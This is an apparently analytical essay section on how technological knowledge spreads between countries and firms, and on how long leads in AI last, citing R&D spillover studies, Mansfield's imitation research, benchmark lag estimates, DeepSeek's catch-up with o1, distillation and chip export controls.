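Counts of telephones and furnaces leave out knowledge that spreads without any particular machine. To capture more of it, *International R&D Spillovers* (Coe and Helpman, 1995) tested whether a country becomes more productive when its trading partners do more research, using data on 22 mostly rich countries from 1971 to 1990.

For each country they added up past business spending on research at home, allowing for the fact that old research loses value. They then built a foreign total by averaging the research of its trading partners, weighted by imports. If a country bought 60 percent of its imports from Germany and 40 percent from France, German research would get a weight of 0.6 and French research 0.4. The simplest equation they estimated was

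log of productivity = constant + 0.097 × log of domestic research + 0.092 × log of foreign research

Doubling foreign research was associated with about 6.6 percent higher productivity, nearly as much as doubling domestic research. In another version, the effect of foreign research depended on how much a country imported. Doubling it was associated with a productivity gain of about 8.5 percent where imports equalled 40 percent of GDP, but only 2 percent where they equalled 10 percent.

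In the 1993 version of their paper, Coe and Helpman also estimated that about a quarter of the worldwide benefit from research in the seven largest economies went to those countries' trade partners. If so, large innovating countries keep most of the gains from their research, even though a single firm usually keeps only a small part of the gains from its own. The sample left out most poorer countries, so the true share going abroad may be higher.

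Keller (1998), in *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-Related?*, soon cast doubt on the role of trade in this result by replacing the real pattern of trade with randomly generated ones. The random patterns produced larger estimates of the benefit from foreign research and explained productivity better than the real one did. If it makes no difference which countries a country buys from, the knowledge may not spread through imports.

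Coe and Hoffmaister (1999), in *Are There International R&D Spillovers Among Randomly Matched Trade Partners?*, replied that Keller's random weights were so similar that they amounted to a simple average of every other country's research. With weights that varied more, the effect almost disappeared, so not just any random weights would do. But a simple average worked about as well as the import-weighted one, so Keller's main doubt remains. Foreign research seems to help, but these data can't show very clearly how its benefits reach other countries.

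Lichtenberg and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie (1998), in *International R&D Spillovers: A Re-Examination*, found a different flaw in Coe and Helpman's weighting. If two countries merged, their trading partners' foreign research would appear to rise even though nobody had done more research. They corrected this and also found that a country gained from research in the places where its own companies invested, which suggests that firms sometimes invest abroad to learn.

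Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister (2008), in *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions*, re-examined the question with 24 countries, data up to 2004 and better statistical methods. Their tests indicated that productivity and research move together in the long run, and do not just appear related because both rise almost everywhere. They also found that countries gained more from foreign research if they had good universities, strong patent protection and rules that made it easy to do business. This agrees with the evidence from Japan and East Germany that a follower needs some ability of its own to use what it gets.

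The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. In the simplest equation, the coefficient on foreign research was 0.213, more than twice the original estimate. It fell to about 0.12 when Coe and colleagues allowed for years of schooling, and to 0.018 when they averaged separate estimates for each country. Doubling foreign research might raise productivity by anywhere from 1 to 16 percent, depending on the method.

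Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum used patents to study how technology spreads between countries in *International Technology Diffusion: Theory and Measurement* (1999). An inventor has to pay for a patent in each country separately and will usually do so only where someone might use or copy the idea, so patents taken out abroad give some indication of where ideas travel. Eaton and Kortum fitted a model to data on patents, research and productivity in the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. They estimated that research done abroad was about two thirds as powerful as research done at home, and that the United States and Japan together drove at least two thirds of the growth in each of the five countries.

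By that estimate, even a leading research country gets a large part of its growth from ideas from elsewhere. This supports Hanson's view that innovators depend heavily on each other, and Kokotajlo's later doubts about maintaining a time lead. But the five countries were open economies with skilled researchers, and none was trying very hard to keep its ideas from the others. Productivity also rises when a country buys better foreign machines, so part of the measured benefit may not come from learning.

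### Use of AI at home and at work

AI models that run on a company's servers can arrive in a country as soon as the company offers the service there. Someone in Benin with a phone can open the same chatbot as someone in Seattle. AI may be one of the fastest technologies ever when measured by arrival, so intensity of use is the more useful measure.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund compared countries using data on AI-related activity on Windows devices and found that the use of language models lags in poor countries. Such data miss people who use AI only on their phones, who are probably more common in poor countries, so the study may overstate the gap in casual use. It is probably a better guide to AI use in office work, which people mostly do on computers.

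Surveys of AI use at work are hard to compare because some count businesses and others count people. In a count of businesses, a company with 10,000 employees and a shop with two each count as one. Counts of users also mix very different kinds of use. A firm where one person asks a chatbot to tidy up emails and a firm where AI agents write most of the software may both count as users, though only the second has changed much about how it produces things. A comparison of AI with the older technologies would ideally use the share of a firm's work that AI does, which yes-or-no surveys don't measure.

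The gap between trying AI and using it to produce goods and services is probably wider in poor countries. A free chatbot needs only a phone and an internet connection. A company that wants AI to run its accounts or its warehouse must pay for each task, keep digital records and find managers who can reorganise the work. If it also wants robots, it faces the expensive loans and unreliable power that delay automation in poor countries. Even smartphones, which are much cheaper than most industrial machinery, took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

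The White House paper on a possible second Great Divergence compares countries on AI investment, performance and adoption. It reports clear leaders on these measures, many of which double every few months. At that speed, a survey can be out of date before publication, and a country six months behind the leaders may trail by several doublings.

It also describes an American policy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports". If that policy worked, foreign use of American AI would rise, and the adoption statistics would show the rest of the world catching up. The older statistics also don't distinguish a country that buys all its steamships from one that builds them. A country where every business ran on Claude or ChatGPT would have an adoption lag near zero and very high intensity of use, but it might still be unable to train such a model, or to keep its businesses running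 if the supplier cut it off.

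## Studies of imitation and leakage between firms

A business that depends on someone else's AI model is much safer if other companies can make an equally good one. Adoption statistics don't show how long such imitation takes, so economists have learned about it mainly by asking companies.

### How long it takes to copy a product

In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first study of imitation costs. They collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States, as Mansfield describes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For each product, they compared what the innovator and a legal imitator spent from the start of applied research to the product's launch. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what copying would cost.

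On average, an imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original and took about 70 percent as long. But for about half of the products, copying took either less than 40 percent as long as the original or longer than the original. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had built up know-how from related products that was not in any patent.

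The lead also depends on when the imitator starts. If a product took five years to develop and a rival starts on the day it goes on sale, taking 70 percent as long, the lead is 3.5 years. But in a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that competitors generally knew about a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. A rival that starts as soon as it hears of the decision may have no finished product to copy, but even if it takes as long as the innovator, it will be only 12 to 18 months behind.

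Knowledge seems to take longer to show up in other firms' research. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how soon American companies built on each other's work. The most common lag was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's partly because a company can know about an idea for years before it publishes anything based on it.

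Patents often did little to delay imitators. Competitors copied 60 percent of the successful patented products in the 1981 study within four years. The median increase in copying costs due to a patent was 11 percent overall and about 30 percent for prescription drugs, which are often easy to copy once a chemist has worked out what is in them. Firms thought that patents had delayed the first imitator by at least four years for about 15 percent of the innovations, and by less than a few months for about half. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper because the firm would have had to disclose its secrets.

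Companies guarded their production processes more closely than their products. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports how seven large chemical firms expected to use new technology abroad in its first five years. They planned to rely mainly on exports for 83 percent of projects aimed at an entirely new process, but for only 4 percent of those aimed at an entirely new product. They mostly meant to make the new products in their own foreign factories. The firms worried that they could not tell whether a foreign firm was illegally using their process.

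At today's growth rates, a lead of 3.5 years would make an economy about 8 percent larger than an otherwise identical follower. If economies doubled every year, the same lead would make it about 11 times as large. But the lead may not stay at 3.5 years. Mansfield's result is a ratio, so if AI cut development from five years to five months, the same 70 percent would give a lead of 3.5 months. This would support Davidson's view that copying speeds up along with invention. However, the ratio comes from firms whose engineers were roughly as capable as the innovator's, while Kokotajlo worried about followers with less capable engineers.

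### The share of the benefit that innovators keep

Imitation matters for dominance partly because it limits what an innovator can earn. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) estimates how much of the benefit of new technology American businesses kept between 1948 and 2001 as Schumpeterian profits, which are the profits a firm makes from innovating. A 2004 version of the paper put the innovators' share at about 2.2 percent, and nearly all the rest went to consumers.

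Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, did not add up the profits from individual inventions. He reasoned that if innovators kep​t much of what new technology saves, businesses as a whole should earn far more than a normal return on their capital when productivity rises. They earned only slightly more. The share is low because innovators do not capture the whole saving at first, and then lose part of what they have as others catch up. If an innovation saves the same amount every year for ever, the innovator's share of its total present value is

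share kept = *a* × *r* ÷ (*r* + *e*)

where *a* is the share it keeps at first, *e* is the rate at which competition erodes that share each year, and *r* is the rate used to discount future benefits. The shoe firm that kept 80 percent of its saving would, with 20 percent erosion and a 5 percent discount rate, end up with only 16 percent of the total. At the same rates, a final share of 2.2 percent corresponds to an initial share of 11 percent.

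A company that kept so little of the benefit from its technology could hardly come to dominate world output by selling it. Nordhaus thought that investors in the technology shares of the 1990s had overlooked how little innovators keep. He called their mistake the alchemist fallacy, because an alchemist who learned to make gold would stop getting rich once everyone could make it and gold became cheap.

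The 2.2 percent is an average over all productivity growth, including improvements that no firm ever owned. It also counts benefits that arrive long after competitors have caught up. A company that could outgrow the world within a year or two would depend on the share of the benefits it kept during that time, which might be much closer to *a* than to 2.2 percent.

Studies of particular innovations suggest that firms do better when they have paid for the research themselves. Mansfield and his colleagues examined 17 industrial innovations, most of ordinary importance. They counted the benefit to society as the resources saved plus the value of the extra output that people bought at the lower price. The median return was 56 percent a year to society and 25 percent to the innovator. The National Science Foundation then paid two other groups, Robert R. Nathan Associates and Foster Associates,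 to repeat the study on 20 innovations each, and both found a much higher return to society than to the innovator.

### Separating spillovers from lost business

A firm's research helps firms that learn from it and hurts firms that lose customers to the better product. A study that measures only the combined effect might find nothing, even if both effects are large. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated the two effects by using one measure of how similar firms' technologies are and another of how similar their products are.

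Bloom and colleagues measured how close two firms were in technology by comparing the fields in which they held patents. The score is 1 if the firms divide their patents among fields in the same proportions and 0 if they have no field in common. If one firm has half its patents in chips and half in software, and another has all of its patents in chips, the score is about 0.71. They calculated closeness in products the same way, from each firm's sales in different industries. Their 2010 draft gives the example of IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola. All four used similar technology, but IBM and Apple competed in personal computers while Intel and Motorola competed in chips. IBM could therefore benefit from Intel's research without losing customers to Intel.

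Firms in the same field may all do more research because the field has become promising, which can look like a spillover. To rule this out, Bloom and colleagues used changes in American tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. They found that firms benefited from other firms' research through spillovers and were harmed by their competitors' research, but that the spillovers were much larger.

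Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with more firms and later data. The median firm's yearly output was 2.345 times its accumulated research spending. The return to society is this ratio multiplied by the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more research, both at the firm itself (0.015) and at firms using similar technology (0.231):

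2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 0.58

An extra dollar of research therefore raises output by about 58 cents a year, of which about 54 cents arises at other firms. The firm's private return leaves out the spillover and adds the business it takes from rivals:

2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 0.14

About 10 of these 14 cents come from taking business from other firms. The calculation assumes that all firms are the same size and equally connected, so it is only a rough guide.

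| Sample | Yearly return to society | Yearly return to the innovator |
|---|---|---|
| 17 industrial innovations, Mansfield and colleagues | 56% | 25% |
| 20 innovations, Nathan Associates | 70% | 36% |
| 20 innovations, Foster Associates | 99% | 24% |
| 705 listed American firms, 1981–2001 | 55% | 21% |
| 1,985 listed American firms, 1985–2015 | 58% | 14% |

The first three rows give the median return on whole innovations, and the last two give the return on an extra dollar of research. Both sets of estimates show that society gains much more than the innovator. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review based on 32 papers from its research network, reached the same conclusion. The size of the gap is less certain. Adhami, an economist at Stanford, inferred spillovers from how soon American firms of different ages go out of business and estimated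 a gap of only 16 percentage points, compared with 44 in the last row.

The effect of a spillover on dominance depends on who receives it as well as how large it is. Leading AI developers use similar technology and sell to the same customers, so each is likely both to learn from the others' research and to lose business because of it. Bloom and colleagues also found that small firms produce smaller spillovers, because they tend to work in niches where few others can use what they discover. A large AI developer working on the standard design therefore probably leaks more useful knowledge to its rivals than a small one with an unusual approach.

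### What foreign-owned plants teach local firms

A company that opens a factory abroad can influence who learns from it. The best-known study of this, Aitken and Harrison's *Do domestic firms benefit from foreign direct investment?*, followed more than 4,000 Venezuelan firms from 1975 to 1989. Plants with more foreign ownership tended to be more productive, but this result was robust only for small enterprises. Plants with no foreign investment became less productive when foreign investment in other plants increased. According to the published version, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and the joint ventures seemed to capture all the gains.

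Local plants can become less productive when they lose customers to a foreign competitor, even if their workers know as much as before. A shoe factory that makes 100,000 pairs a year with fixed costs of $1 million has to recover $10 on each pair. If it loses a fifth of its customers, it has to recover $12.50. Its workers might even have learned something from the foreign plant, with the loss of customers hiding the benefit.

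In *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?*, Javorcik suspected that spillovers from foreign companies were more likely to reach their suppliers than their competitors, where economists had been looking. A foreign company has good reason to keep its methods from competitors, but it gains if its suppliers deliver better parts. Javorcik tested this with a yearly survey of Lithuanian firms from 1996 to 2000 that covered about 85 percent of output in each sector.

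The study found that when foreign presence among a manufacturing industry's customers rose by one standard deviation, each local firm in the supplying industry produced about 15 percent more. It found no robust evidence of gains for local firms that competed with foreign ones or bought from foreign suppliers. The benefit came from plants with shared foreign and local ownership, which tend to buy more of their materials locally, and not from fully foreign-owned plants.

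Javorcik also describes a Czech company that made aluminium castings for cars and won a contract with a multinational, whose staff then visited for two days a month to improve its quality control. The company later used the improved methods on parts for other customers. In a World Bank survey in Latvia, a third of the firms that supplied multinationals said the multinationals had helped them. Only 14 percent of Latvian firms said they had learned about new technologies from foreign firms in their own sector, while 29 percent said they had lost market share to those firms.

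*When Does FDI Have Positive Spillovers?* (2013) found the same pattern in 17 former communist countries, with consistent gains for suppliers and no consistent effect on competitors. Keller's more optimistic evidence of gains within an industry comes largely from rich countries, where local firms are better able to use what they see. In poorer countries, foreign investment seems to spread the skills that the investor wants to share. This helps living standards, but a supplier that learns to make better castings is still far from being able to make a car, although it can sell the castings to the investor's rivals.

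### Whether diffusion between firms has slowed

Most of these studies describe the late twentieth century, and leading firms may since have become harder to catch up with. *The Best versus the Rest*, a 2016 OECD study by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, compared the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry with all the others across 24 countries. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by 2.8 percent a year at the leading firms and 0.6 percent at the rest. In services, it grew by 3.6 and 0.4 percent. At those rates, the gap widened over the 12 years by about 30 percent in manufacturing and 46 percent in services.

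The firms in the leading 5 percent change from year to year, so the gap could widen even if each leader were soon replaced. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence that any one firm can stay ahead.

In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2019), Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates looked for the cause using a model in which a leader and a follower compete in each industry, and the follower can catch up by inventing or copying. If copying gets harder, leaders stay ahead for longer, some followers stop trying, and fewer new firms enter. They compared this explanation with lower company taxes, higher research subsidies and higher costs of starting a business, and found that slower diffusion of knowledge fitted the American trends best. They also showed that patents had become more concentrated among the firms that already held the most, especially after 2000, which suggests that leaders were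 using them to keep followers out.

This evidence is indirect, because it rests on the effects that the model predicts slower copying would have. Followers may instead know what the leaders do but be unable to profit from doing it. A retailer with 5,000 shops can spread the cost of expensive logistics software over all of them, while one with five shops has too few to recover the cost, even if it understands the software perfectly. Higher prices could also explain part of the gap, since economists usually measure a firm's output by its sales, and a firm that faces little competition can charge more for the same work. Andrews and colleagues tried to correct for this and still found a widening gap.

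Lucking and colleagues, by contrast, found that spillovers were about as large in 2010–2015 as in the late 1980s, after a temporary rise around the dot-com boom. Both results could be true, because Lucking and colleagues studied listed companies that hold patents, while the OECD's laggards include many firms that do no research. Knowledge may still spread well among strong competitors but reach weaker firms more slowly. If so, an AI developer would have little protection from its closest rivals, and the rest of the economy would remain far behind all of them.

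### What a developer could expect from secrecy

These studies allow a rough estimate of how long a developer that relies on secrecy alone would keep its lead. If it spends two years developing a system, rivals need a year to find out how it works, and copying it takes them 70 percent of the original development time, the lead is 1 + 1.4, or 2.4 years. A company with Anthropic's 0.07 percent of world output needs about 10.5 doublings to match the rest of the world combined, so its output would have to double about every 12 weeks throughout the lead while the rest of the world hardly grew.

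The real lead would probably be shorter, because rivals may already be working on the same idea and secrecy does not protect against independent invention. The executives surveyed by Levin and colleagues rated secrecy as a weak way to protect new products, well below being first, though they thought it worked better for processes. Mansfield's figures also cover only legal imitation.

These estimates are for typical innovations, but dominance would require a very unusual one. If 99 innovations each held off imitators for two years and one did so for 30, the average would be less than 2.3 years, which would hide the exception. Mansfield's 48 products include some that cost as much to copy as to invent, mostly where the innovator had special know-how. A developer far ahead in AI might resemble those cases more than the average one.

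An advanced AI would also differ from a new drug or machine because it would help its owner make the next version. By the time a rival had copied the first version, the leader might be using the third. Mansfield's ratio applies to one product at a time, so it can't show how long a firm could stay ahead this way.

Other differences would help the followers. Mansfield found that firms adopt an innovation sooner when it is more profitable, and that firms that do a lot of research are quicker to adopt what others have developed. Probably few of the products in his sample were worth more than a small fraction of what a leading AI system would be worth to a competitor. Rivals would have reason to spend far more copying it than any drug company spent copying a pill, and governments might help them.

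## How long leads in AI have lasted

AI developers release new models every few weeks, and outsiders soon test most of them on the same tasks. This makes leads in AI easier to measure than leads in drugs or machinery, where Mansfield had to rely on what firms told him. The followers in most estimates are Chinese developers and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Two Loops*, a paper on China's AI strategy, Luong (2026) notes that most Chinese labs publish their models, so the two groups overlap heavily. The leading American developers mostly keep their models closed, so customers can send questions to a model but cannot get a copy of it.

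### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight AI models lagged the world's best models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, according to Epoch AI, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. For each day, Epoch measured the time since the world's best model was last not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

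Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models were on average 7 months behind American ones between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag varied from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in the spring of 2024, because no Chinese developer passed OpenAI's GPT-4 until 14 months after its release.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation got a similar result with a different method. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined, on nine benchmarks. It treated models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimated the ability *a* of each model and the difficulty *d* of each task together. The chance that a model solves a task is

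1 ÷ (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

so a model solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. V4 Pro came out about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had more than 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking. Earlier open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. By October Z.ai had a successor, GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts 6 to 7 months behind.

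| Followers | Period or model | Skills tested | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight | January to May 2026 | General | 4 to 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese | 2023 to 2025 | General | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
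| Open-weight | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures show no steady trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap moves in cycles. A leading developer jumps ahead with a breakthrough, and then the others work out what it did. Cloutier and colleagues ran their own tests on models from three periods, each of which began with such a jump. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, which opened the second period. In the third, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catching up takes half as long in each new period. But three periods are very few, and the drop from 8.5 months to 6 is much smaller than a halving.

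The latest scores conflict on how far Chinese models trail American ones. After DeepSeek released a new model in September 2026, the best Chinese models scored 3 percent below the best American ones on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a larger gap on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly lowered the Chinese models' scores. The article suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six.

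The leading American companies are probably much closer to each other. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a major model every 51 days on average since late 2025. If each release puts its developer in front, a public lead lasts about seven weeks.

### Why a lag on benchmarks can mislead

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define a lag. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 100 on January 1 and one that scores 110 on July 1, and a follower releases one that scores 105 on October 1. The lag is nine months if we count from the January model, which the follower has beaten, or three months if we count from the July model, which still scores higher. If we draw a straight line between the leader's two scores, the line reaches 105 around April 1, which makes the lag six months. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 discusses these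 choices in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers fitting a smooth line.

Epoch AI's figure of four months for open-weight models comes from a lenient definition. Epoch AI also found that these models were on average 8 points behind on its index. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, which is close to CAISI's figure of eight months.

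The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises the model's score more than its usefulness. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI included private tests and committed to its list beforehand, so it did not choose tests because V4 Pro had done badly on them.

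Easy tests also hide differences between models. On one mathematics benchmark, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a private programming benchmark they scored 44 and 78. In April 2026, about when CAISI measured a lag of eight months, Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford's yearly AI Index that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7 percent. Both figures can be right, because a small difference in scores can take a long time to close.

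Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how misleading one test can be. It beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing the visible parts of websites and apps, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as almost gone. A week later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed an average of 28.5. K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser, while the best American models did so in about 20.

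Some errors make followers look worse than they are. The two institutes switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results. Ability benchmarks also leave out price. V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and a business that needs only V4 Pro's level of ability might prefer it to the leaders' models.

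Lags measured by benchmarks probably understate the leaders' advantage, because the gaps are largest on the tests that are hardest to prepare for. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work even though K3 scored higher on their own tests.

### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

The best-known case of imitation in AI began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. It was the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. It also published the graph that Davidson thought was so helpful to imitators, but it kept the training recipe secret and showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning.

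Other developers already had some clues. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI had published research on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and hired a well-known specialist in the subject. By mid-2024, every major lab was publishing work on giving models more computing power while they answer.

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, about four months after the preview of o1 and five weeks after the full version. It had to work out its own training method. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes an early version that was rewarded only for correct answers in a readable format, mostly in mathematics and programming. This version learned to reason at length without human examples to imitate. DeepSeek then added a few thousand worked examples, because the early version's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The paper also reports that scoring every step separately and searching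 through a tree of possible steps did not work well.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations. Epoch AI also estimates ten times as many for o1, but calls that figure speculative. About 3.3 × 10^24 of R1's calculations went into DeepSeek-V3, the general model that DeepSeek started from, so teaching it to reason took less than a fifth of the total. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI thinks many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

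A company without a model like V3 could not have copied o1 so quickly. DeepSeek had finished V3 only in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, which V3 roughly matched. As with Japan's cotton mills and East Germany's electronics firms, the information was most useful to a follower that was already close to the leader.

R1 was also not quite as good as o1. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, it scored about 12 points lower on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. DeepSeek closed this gap with an update in May 2025, 8.5 months after the preview of o1. But OpenAI had already released o3, which no Chinese model had passed on Epoch AI's index by the end of 2025. DeepSeek copied the breakthrough within months, far faster than most firms in Mansfield's studies copied a product, but OpenAI kept a lead.

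### Publication, staff, outputs and theft

DeepSeek published R1's method and the model itself, so other developers could build on them. Even with sparse information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But publication also helps leaders, because American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and apply the ideas with far more computing power. This is one reason Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas does much to shrink the gap between rich and poor developers.

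Researchers carry know-how when they change jobs, which Qian, a researcher at GovAI, examines in the essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026). The head of Moonshot AI and the chief AI scientist of Tencent both returned to China from the United States, but they are exceptions. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. Still, a few people may be enough to spread know-how, as Samuel Slater's cotton mill showed.

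A follower can also put questions to the leader's model and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to another model.

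Distillation works less well when the model being trained is smaller. One model trained on R1's answers scored 73 percent on a hard mathematics contest, close to R1's 80 percent, but the smallest scored 29 percent. Distilled models also tend to do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other work, and they still need some trial and error of their own to reason well.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If the leader has ten times as much computing power and distillation cuts the follower's needs fourfold, the follower is still short by a factor of 2.5. The follower can come close to the leader but can hardly overtake it, because it is learning from a model the leader already has. The leader can also make distillation harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened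 its defences in October 2026, and that hiding a model's reasoning is another obstacle.

Theft would be the fastest way for an advance to spread. Someone who stole the file containing a trained model could run it almost at once, without repeating the research or the training, so the lead on that model would fall to nearly zero. In Romer's terms, this would close an idea gap but not the object gap, because the thief would still need enough chips to run the model for many users. The thief also would not necessarily know how to make the next model. A stolen training recipe would take longer to use but would help with later models as well.

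### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

Followers also benefit because any given level of ability soon becomes cheap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

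If costs fall 13-fold a year, they fall tenfold in about 11 months. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget for running AI could then do what the leader had been doing 11 months earlier, if somebody sells the cheaper model or gives it away. Epoch AI has also found that models small enough to run on a home computer trail the best models by a year or less.

Falling costs spread the gains from AI very quickly, but they do much less to spread the ability to develop it. The leader saves money too, which it can spend on more experiments or more copies of its best model. A follower may therefore be able to reproduce last year's results for almost nothing and still be no closer to reproducing this year's.

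### Chips and export controls

Followers have far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Developers use most of their computing power for experiments, so a shortage slows research as well as the final training run. Qian points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for missing chips.

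The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers got around this partly by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In autumn 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on these rentals. Tom's Hardware cites reports that data centres in the region now have idle chips and that Z.ai has delayed its releases. China's own chips are a weak substitute so far. Huawei's next AI chip will do 2 quadrillion simple calculations a second, while Nvidia's newest does up to 50 quadrillion.

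It is too early to see how the new rules affect the lag. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap in computing power had been fairly stable, which might explain why the gap in ability had been stable too. It expected little narrowing over the next two or three years. Over a longer period, China could catch up in making chips.

China may restrict exports as well. On October 16, 2026, it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. According to AsiaOne's report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If the final rules discouraged developers from publishing them, the rest of the world could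 fall further behind the United States even if China's own lag stayed the same.

### Models that stay inside the company

All the measured lags compare models that outsiders can test. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Many employees no longer believe their companies can release their strongest models safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

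Comparing public models understates the leaders' advantage, because companies can finish training a model months before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A Chinese model passed GPT-4 within 14 months of the release, or about 21 months after OpenAI finished training it. For Claude Fable 5, Cloutier and colleagues estimate a gap of about 114 days between the end of training and release, if training ended in mid-February 2026.

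Followers also delay their releases, so only the difference in delays adds to the lead visible in public models. Suppose a follower's public models are seven months behind the leader's. If the leader waits five months before each release and the follower waits one, the real lag is 11 months.

A model used only inside the company is also harder to copy, because rivals can't train on its answers and may not know what it can do. The company gives up the income from selling it, the trade-off Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed about, but can still use the model for its own research.

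### Whether AI-assisted research is widening the gap

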